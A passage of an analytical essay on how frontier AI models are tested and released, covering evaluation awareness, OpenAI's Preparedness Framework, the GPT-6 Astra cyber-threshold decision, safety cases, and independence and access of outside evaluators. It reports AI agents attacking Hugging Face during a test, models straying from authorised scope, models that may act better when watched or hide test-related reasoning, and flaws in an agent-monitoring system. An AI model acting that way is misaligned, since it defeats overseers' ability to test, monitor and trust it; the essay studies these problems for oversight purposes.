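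Even real conversations, such as those Williams and colleagues used to simulate deployment, may contain clues that a system is being tested. When Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of a conversation, the models still rated the conversation differently depending on which company's model had written the original.

Developers could also train models not to reason about tests, but the models might only learn to stop writing that reasoning down. In one of OpenAI's tests for whether a model will falsify records, reasoning about scoring or oversight fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of capabilities training to 2.7% in the released o3, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says it cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or not to write down its reasoning about the test.

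Evidence from inside the model could help distinguish these explanations. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to internal activity and to versions of a model in which the developer has suppressed awareness of testing. Apollo is one of those evaluators and so has an interest in getting this access, but the o3 experiment would have been impossible without permission to edit the model's reasoning. Internal methods also have weaknesses beyond the problem of format. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's results as showing that suppression reduced remarks about testing but had much less effect on awareness that the model did not put into writing.

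Developers can compare test results with behaviour in real use, as a road test does for a car. OpenAI found reasoning about scoring or oversight in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies and about 0.01% of sampled conversations between its own staff and Codex. However, if a model behaves well only when its reasoning suggests that someone is watching, it will also behave better in monitored traffic than elsewhere. Developers who monitor the public product also find problems only after users have met them. They can reduce this delay by monitoring models that their own staff use before release, which is how OpenAI found several of the incidents it shared with METR.

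In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because those models might have learned to evade detection. It added that traditional pre-release testing cannot rule this out, and that doing so would take deep access to a developer's internal systems.

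## How test results enter the decision to release

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even when its tests leave room for doubt. Several have published frontier safety frameworks, which describe in advance how they will decide. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three of these policies, all of which include tests designed to draw out a model's full capabilities, rules on when to run them, and conditions for halting development or deployment if the safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the procedure in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

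### From the threshold to the signature

OpenAI first chooses which capabilities to track. To qualify, a capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm, which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also go beyond what people could cause with the tools of 2021, and be immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025 three capabilities qualified, and OpenAI set two thresholds for each.

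| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
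| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

These thresholds concern mass harm. The hypothetical medical chatbot would cross none of them even if 2% of its dosage advice were dangerous, so a "below High" rating does not mean that its advice is safe for a patient.

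OpenAI then runs automated tests that approximate each capability. Every test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached the real capability threshold. To approximate what a determined attacker could achieve, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools available. Experts can follow up with "deep dives", such as red teaming or laboratory studies. OpenAI wanted automated tests partly because it was releasing models more often. They save time, but OpenAI can stop testing if a model stays below every indicative threshold, so a dangerous model that the automated tests miss may never get a deep dive.

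Testers rarely find the most a model can do, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound. It leaves a margin for error but doesn't publish how large that margin is. Suppose experts believe that a model able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen would, at its best, score at least 80% on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The developer might set its indicative threshold at 60%, in case attackers can get 20 points more out of the model than its own testers did. A model that scores 50% counts as below the threshold, but if attackers can get 35 points more, it can reach 85% and the finding is wrong.

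With a score of 70% in this example, the developer could no longer rule out that the model is dangerous. The score would not show that it is, since the laboratory trial with novices found that good scores on biology tests need not translate into successful work. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule the danger out. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe, which is sensible when a mistaken release could kill thousands of people.

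A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads the results and decides what they show. It uses what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" rather than relying on a single score. This lets the group disregard a badly designed test, but also explain away an inconvenient result.

If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before release. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have them in place during development. The advisory group receives a report that lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or proposes stronger safeguards or a different kind of release.

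OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on release and can accept the remaining risk. The advisory group cannot block the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review it and require reports on it, and the board itself can reverse it.

### Who decides and who finds out

OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's chair and members. The members serve one-year terms. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation on capability levels. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the results and its reasons for releasing the model, though it may redact or summarise them to protect safety or intellectual property.

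The other two large developers arranged this differently, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the companies' 2025 policies. Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. When a Google DeepMind model reached an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve the response plan. The examples given were DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, "and/or" Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

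OpenAI's arrangement concentrates power in one person, but outsiders know whom to ask about a bad decision. Google DeepMind's names three possible councils, joined by "and/or", so it is more exposed to Bovens's problem of many hands, in which responsibility is hard to assign because many people contributed to a decision. But a council may catch mistakes that a single executive would miss.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

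OpenAI first placed a model at Critical in the summer of 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the cybersecurity threshold. The company had decided this the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Many Astra workloads stayed paused after that while OpenAI moved them to more secure systems.

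By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known security flaws, but it might have seen some of these flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

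The definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". A developer that wanted to avoid that label could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not many. OpenAI took the stricter view, although it meant delays and extra safeguards. It first limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, planned to widen access for defenders later, and warned ordinary customers that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. The decision is good evidence that a threshold can affect what a company sells.

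It is less clear whether OpenAI kept to its own procedure. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said that if a model reached Critical in cybersecurity, it would halt development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, eleven days after the first finding on Astra, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Meanwhile, it continued some smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra.

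OpenAI can reply that it put new security requirements in place before restarting that run, and that these were the safeguards it had promised to specify. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, because the 2025 framework had no Critical standard to compare the new requirements with. OpenAI wrote the standard after it knew which model would have to meet it.

### Two other release decisions

Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the model as an example of one it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

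The 2025 framework covers staying within scope under its safeguards, not its thresholds. For a model with High or Critical abilities, OpenAI has to argue that the model won't cause severe harm on its own initiative, for example by showing that it consistently follows instructions. A model that strays from its scope undermines that argument. In this case, bad results in alignment tests apparently stopped a release even though no capability threshold was at issue. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' unease.

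Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 after judging that the model had reached its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns known weapons, but not the next, which concerns novel ones. The judgment about novel weapons is harder to support because it is a claim about what the model cannot do. It rests on the system card's comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1.

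Comparing a model with its predecessor saves a lot of testing, and if the predecessor was well below the threshold, a slightly stronger model probably is too. But if testers underestimated Mythos 5.1, they may have underestimated Opus 5.5 in the same way. Also, if each of five successive models scores 4 points higher than the last, the fifth scores 20 points above the starting point, even though none differed much from the model before it. A developer can guard against this by comparing every model with the same fixed threshold and repeating the expensive tests from time to time.

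### Risks before release

A decision about release cannot prevent harm that a model does during internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in a test. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, which suggests that those products had stronger safeguards than its own tests did.

The 2025 framework covered some internal use. A model rated High for cybersecurity needed safeguards against its own misbehaviour before staff used it on a large scale, but it needed safeguards against malicious users only before external release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's risk assessment to released models and "in some cases" to internal use, where a model might get around human oversight.

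After the attack, OpenAI tightened its controls on internal work. It had not previously monitored all training and other runs in which models used tools, but by 18 August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

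By November, OpenAI described three stages with a safety review between them: research in sealed environments, use by its own staff, and release to outsiders. This is an improvement on a single check before release, because staff use can expose company systems to a dangerous model long before any customer sees it. However, OpenAI says that the advisory group "may" review its decisions and the board committee "may" oversee them, without saying when they must.

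### What a safety case adds to a list of scores

A developer with good results on twenty tests still has to explain why those results show the model is safe enough to release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to give this explanation, and proposes safety cases as one way to do it.

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. For Astra, the claim might be that malicious users cannot get serious help with attacks on hardened systems. The argument might be that the model refuses most such requests and a separate filter catches the rest. As evidence, OpenAI could cite its own tests, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

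Suppose Astra fails to refuse 8.5% of requests, and the separate filter catches 90% of the same requests. If the two safeguards fail independently, 0.85% of requests will get past both (8.5% × 10%). If the filter misses every request that Astra fails to refuse, all 8.5% will get through. The safeguards' separate scores are the same in both cases. Writing out the argument shows that it assumes the safeguards fail independently, so the developer needs to test them together.

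A safety case also has to address contrary evidence. To study Astra's conduct, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and gave models an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But AISI later reported that Astra carried out unrequested attacks in 29.2% of runs of a different exercise. A safety case claiming that Astra stays within its authorised scope would have to explain both results or limit the claim to situations like those in OpenAI's tests.

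In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which is before release is even considered. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

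The documents proposed in OpenAI's guidelines would cover how developers train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language account of the guidelines, explains that someone from another team would then write a dissent report, looking for weaknesses in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team would have to respond. The chief scientist and senior leaders from research and safety would review the case, and any of them could veto the training run. OpenAI would have a plan ready for pausing all the runs that depended on the case if a new security flaw undermined it.

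The dissent report addresses an obvious weakness of safety cases, which is that a team that wants to continue will look for evidence that it should. The individual vetoes also go further than the release procedure in the 2025 framework, under which the advisory group could not block the chief executive. But everyone with a veto would be a senior employee of OpenAI. The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express points out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and don't cover internal use or public release.

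A structured argument can still be wrong. Outside reviewers challenged Google DeepMind's case that its model was incapable of scheming, and METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research did not support its conclusion. Reviewers could identify the weak steps because the developers had written down their arguments and shared them. OpenAI's guidelines would give its board committee and auditors access to the safety cases, which would allow similar criticism before a training run goes ahead.

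### Developers as their own judges

Critics of these frameworks object that the developer judges itself. It sets the threshold, runs most of the tests, interprets the results, and can change the threshold if it becomes inconvenient. Even an honest company will find it hard to be strict about a model that was expensive to train.

Companies sometimes change their frameworks. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks in 2025, saying the danger did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed other remedies. Anthropic made a more serious change in February 2026, when it removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

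One defence of such a condition is that a pause by one company does little good if a less careful rival carries on. OpenAI has a narrower provision, which allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first establish that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

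The argument about rivals has some force. If no company would keep a promise to stop under competition, making one gives the public false assurance, and a weaker promise may at least be honest. But Anthropic's original pledge was most valuable in a close race, when a company has the strongest reason to release a model before it is ready, and the new policy removes the commitment in that situation. OpenAI's provision is easier to defend because it applies only after a rival has acted and limits how far OpenAI can go, although OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

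Developers also reply that they have to revise their frameworks as they learn. This is reasonable, and the changes OpenAI made in the summer of 2026 added requirements. OpenAI promises that when it makes material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it will present them to its board committee and publish them, with reasons, within 30 days. Readers can then check whether a change made the rules stricter or looser, and whether OpenAI already knew of a model that would benefit from it. But they will learn of the change only after it has taken effect, and they can't reverse it.

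OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision, so it is a forum in Bovens's sense, and a more powerful one than the readers of a system card. However, it is part of the organisation whose decisions it reviews, and it depends largely on that organisation's staff for test results.

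## Who tests, with what access and whose money

Boards that review a release and customers who read a system card depend on whoever ran the tests. Outside evaluators often depend on the developer for access and sometimes for money. An inspector who depends on a company for work has a reason to be lenient. It is hard to show that inspectors are lenient, because readers can't tell from a favorable report whether the inspector played down problems or found none.

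### An experiment with pollution auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants have to submit pollution audits by private firms. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a system in which plants no longer did either. They randomly moved 233 of the 473 plants in their sample to the new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the results.

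The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, set above the going rate.
- Engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall that came mostly from the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement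 did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so they could not tell how much each change contributed. A regulator who copied only the central fund might see a smaller improvement.

AI evaluation most resembles the old system in Gujarat in that the party being tested chooses the tester. A developer can drop an evaluator who embarrasses it, just as a plant could drop an auditor. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model.

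Other parts of the reform would be harder to copy. An engineer can put a second probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but evaluators have no agreed instrument for measuring whether a model is misaligned. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to assign at random, while only a few organisations can test a frontier model in depth. The plants also reported to a regulator that could punish them. The experiment is strong evidence that badly designed incentives corrupt inspection and that better ones can repair it, but much weaker evidence that independent evaluators would change a developer's conduct if nobody could penalise the developer.

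### What each level of access can establish

Even honest evaluators can report only on what the developer lets them see. Much of the vocabulary for describing this access comes from a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Apollo Research, which took part in the research, published a summary under the same title (2024). The table applies these terms, and the intermediate "grey-box" level that evaluators also use, to the hypothetical medical chatbot.

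| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends questions and reads the answers | How often the chatbot gives dangerous advice on those questions |
| Grey-box | Also sees some of what lies behind the answers, such as raw reasoning, or gets a version without filters | Whether the chatbot knows the lethal dose and merely declines to give it |
| White-box | Also examines and alters the weights and internal activity | Whether the chatbot's advice changes when testers suppress its awareness of being tested |
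| Outside-the-box | Reads documents and training records, and talks to staff | Whether the company tested the version it sells, and who overruled the doctors who objected |

Outside-the-box access is a different kind of access, not a higher level. A tester with all of a model's weights still couldn't tell that the developer had built 20 versions and reported the luckiest score. The developer's paperwork could show this, but a tester without the model would have to trust the scores in it.

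Apollo's work on GPT-5.5 shows what one level of access beyond black-box can add. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a sandbagging test like the one on o3, in which a high score might count against the model. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly. With black-box access, Apollo would have seen only this reassuring result. But it could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test. It found none in comparison samples. The model may have answered correctly because it is honest about its abilities or because it guessed what the test was for, and only the reasoning gave Apollo grounds to consider the second explanation. METR and Apollo have had this kind of access to OpenAI's models since GPT-5.

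Training records can settle some claims that no test of the finished model can. If a developer says it never rewarded its model for hiding mistakes, an outsider could check this against records of what the training process rewarded, which the developer would never publish. Apollo Research argues that the outsider could then report only the conclusion, making the claim more credible without revealing the developer's secrets. Apollo concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than any outsider could, but argues that detecting scheming takes a separate skill, which an evaluator can develop by working with several developers.

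Access to documents and staff also lets evaluators examine a whole company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers provided their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of tying it to product launches. A periodic schedule suits the risks of internal use, because a test just before release comes too late to catch them. METR could disclose a developer's non-public information only with that developer's approval.

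Short deadlines limit what evaluators can do with their access. Some get no time with a model before release, some get less than a week, and a few get more than 20 business days. In a week, a team can run a test it has already built, but it probably can't design a new one, find out that its scoring is broken, fix the scoring and run the test again. Computing power also affects results. In one set of AISI's cyber tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top budget.

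Brundage and colleagues, in their January 2026 paper on auditing, turned such differences into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- **Level 1** resembles today's better outside evaluations. Auditors examine a particular system for a limited time, and rely heavily on what the company tells them.
- **Level 2** requires much more non-public information and less trust in the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
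- **Level 3** begins to address the possibility that the company is deliberately deceiving its auditors.
- **Level 4** involves continuous verification that would be strong enough for governments to rely on in a treaty.

For the medical chatbot, a level 1 auditor might rerun the dosage test and read the company's account of how it fixed the errors. At level 2, the auditor would obtain the original transcripts and interview the people who scored them. By level 4, auditors would also need a way to verify that nobody had forged the transcripts and that patients were using the same model that was tested. The top two levels depend partly on technology that researchers have not yet developed.

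The scale is useful mainly because it discourages people from treating all outside reviews alike. "Independently audited" could describe level 1 or level 4. But the scale doesn't cover who should pay the auditor, and a level 2 audit by a firm that fears losing the contract could be less useful than a level 1 audit by a firm without that fear.

### The pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on frontier developers to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). These embedded evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models were aligned. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do this too.

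Six days later, more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter setting out what such access would have to involve. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as staff of several evaluation organisations. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) contains five conditions:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control. Developers do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
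2. **Several viewpoints.** Developers embed multiple organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
3. **Openness.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. They can speak freely to the developer's board. Developers may redact only to protect certain critical interests, such as security and privacy, and only through a process with a time limit.
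4. **Protection from retaliation.** Developers do not sue or otherwise punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can count on their funding even when they reach them.
5. **Access.** Evaluators see what the developer's own highly privileged employees see, apart from customers' sensitive data, and can talk to staff candidly and one to one.

Many of the signatories work for organisations that would do the evaluating, so they had an interest in some of this. But the conditions would also require evaluators to disclose their conflicts of interest and give up other business with the companies they examine.

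On the day the letter came out, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. The evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, watch models during training and speak directly to staff. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

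This promise comes close to meeting the fifth condition, on access, but appears to fail the first, on independence, because Accenture already had a business partnership with Anthropic and helps companies and governments deploy AI. If its evaluators found Claude unsafe for some purpose, its consultants might have to tell clients for whom they had just installed it.

Anthropic could reply that Accenture, unlike a small evaluation firm, has thousands of other clients and can survive losing one. It argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve the tests. That is plausible for everyday failures in business software, but this knowledge is less obviously relevant to testing whether a model is hiding its aims. Anthropic said it would announce more evaluators and that Accenture would also work with other AI companies.

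### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI tried deep access before Altman made his pledge. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers saw internal code and documents, spoke to some technical staff and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

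OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The pilot shows that deep access can make a company's systems safer even if outsiders learn little about how unsafe they were.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. The table draws on the announcement as quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

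| Evaluator | What it will assess | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | A team of six for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model and samples of its activity from that run |
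| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, test results and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What goes on inside models during training | Researchers on site, using Goodfire's software to analyse models' internal activity |

OpenAI said the evaluators would use some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six technology companies signed that voluntary deal in September, and it includes independent assessments.

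Apollo's terms are the clearest on publication and improve on the summer pilot. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, even evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Employees' statements are harder to publish. If an OpenAI researcher tells Apollo that her team skipped an important test, Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company some control over what may be the best source of evidence about work that left no records.

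The other evaluators have narrower terms. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. METR can choose its priorities within the one training run, but OpenAI said in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the evaluators' teams and decides which OpenAI staff they can speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so the magazine is not neutral, but the terms it describes come largely from the announcements.

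OpenAI answered some of the criticism in comments to the broadcaster NPR, which Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits* relays. It said that embedded evaluation had no established standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, but according to the same account they have to involve OpenAI's management first. An employee with a complaint about management is unlikely to be candid then.

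The agreements do well on the open letter's second condition, because OpenAI chose four organisations with different skills. They fall short on the fifth, because the engagements are short and the evaluators have no access to Slack, where much of a company's ordinary conversation takes place. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but concludes that they don't meet Altman's pledge. He also points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which was one of the main jobs Amodei had proposed for embedded evaluators. Of those jobs, this one would help most with the doubt about whether OpenAI kept to its own framework when GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical threshold.

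### Who pays, and how many people it buys

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the work is urgent, and that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". A pool would resemble the central fund in Gujarat if someone other than the developers decided who got the money. If each developer paid into the pool but still picked its own evaluator, the evaluator would have almost as much reason to please the developer as it does when the developer pays it directly.

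METR says that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic has discussed having METR take part in embedded evaluation at METR's own expense. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties could influence METR's judgement even if no developer pays it. However, METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. This is some evidence against bias, though not proof, because an evaluator that wanted to protect Anthropic could easily have kept quiet.

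Goodfire has the most complicated position. Mowshowitz thinks its work for OpenAI looks much like a contractor's. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence. But Goodfire sells tools for understanding models and has just placed them inside OpenAI, one of the largest potential customers in the world, so it has a lot to lose from a critical report.

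Some evaluators have rules for conflicts of interest. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company, and turns down work that would misrepresent its findings. Rules like these deal with individuals' shareholdings, but they can't remove an evaluator's dependence on being invited back by the companies it tests.

Evaluators are also short of people. Three outsiders, two of them from METR, investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. They had two days on site at first, and six in total. OpenAI's agents had left so much material that the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They described these agents as having much worse judgement than human researchers. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to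 understand".

Independence would not have helped with this, and neither would more access, since the team already had more records than it could read. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, which could pay to train many more people. But if most of that money goes to one firm, developers will be able to get more evaluation without having much more choice of who does it.

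### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak and Balesni both say OpenAI told them they were fired over their contact with outside evaluators. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said he was told that he had spoken too much to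 outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing.

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in an open letter. The leaders denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns and said OpenAI remained committed to embedding outside evaluators. They did not describe the breach, saying the company generally keeps employment matters private.

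Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed the researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Both sides therefore seem to accept that dealings with evaluators played some part in the dismissals. They disagree about whether those dealings broke the rules and whether OpenAI used them as a pretext. Nobody outside the company can settle this without seeing the evidence. OpenAI may have good reason to keep the evidence private, but it would also have reason to do so if the evidence were weak.

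The effect on evaluation doesn't depend much on who is right. An employee deciding how much to tell METR now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs, and that at least two of them say they never learned exactly what they had done wrong. Some employees will say less to be safe. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing precise rules about what staff may tell an evaluator. The open letter's fourth condition protects evaluators against retaliation but doesn't specifically mention the employees who talk to them, even though those employees have more to lose.

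Balesni also said that, in the week he left, he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to bargain when Altman had already promised access like an employee's, and said nobody had a good answer.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have serious reasons for keeping some things from evaluators. An evaluator who knows how a company trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival, or publish a detail that helps one. Storing a copy of the weights on a non-profit's servers gives foreign intelligence services another place to steal them from. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue for going beyond black-box access, and discuss the security threats to remote evaluations and the safeguards these evaluations would need. Longer evaluations also cost money and can delay a launch.

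Evaluators can also have accidents. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Evaluators sometimes need models with lowered safeguards, as AISI did for its tests of Astra, so a mistake in their set-up can be more dangerous than one by an ordinary customer. OpenAI's own agents also escaped from a test, so the incidents are a reason to improve containment everywhere, not to keep tests inside the company.

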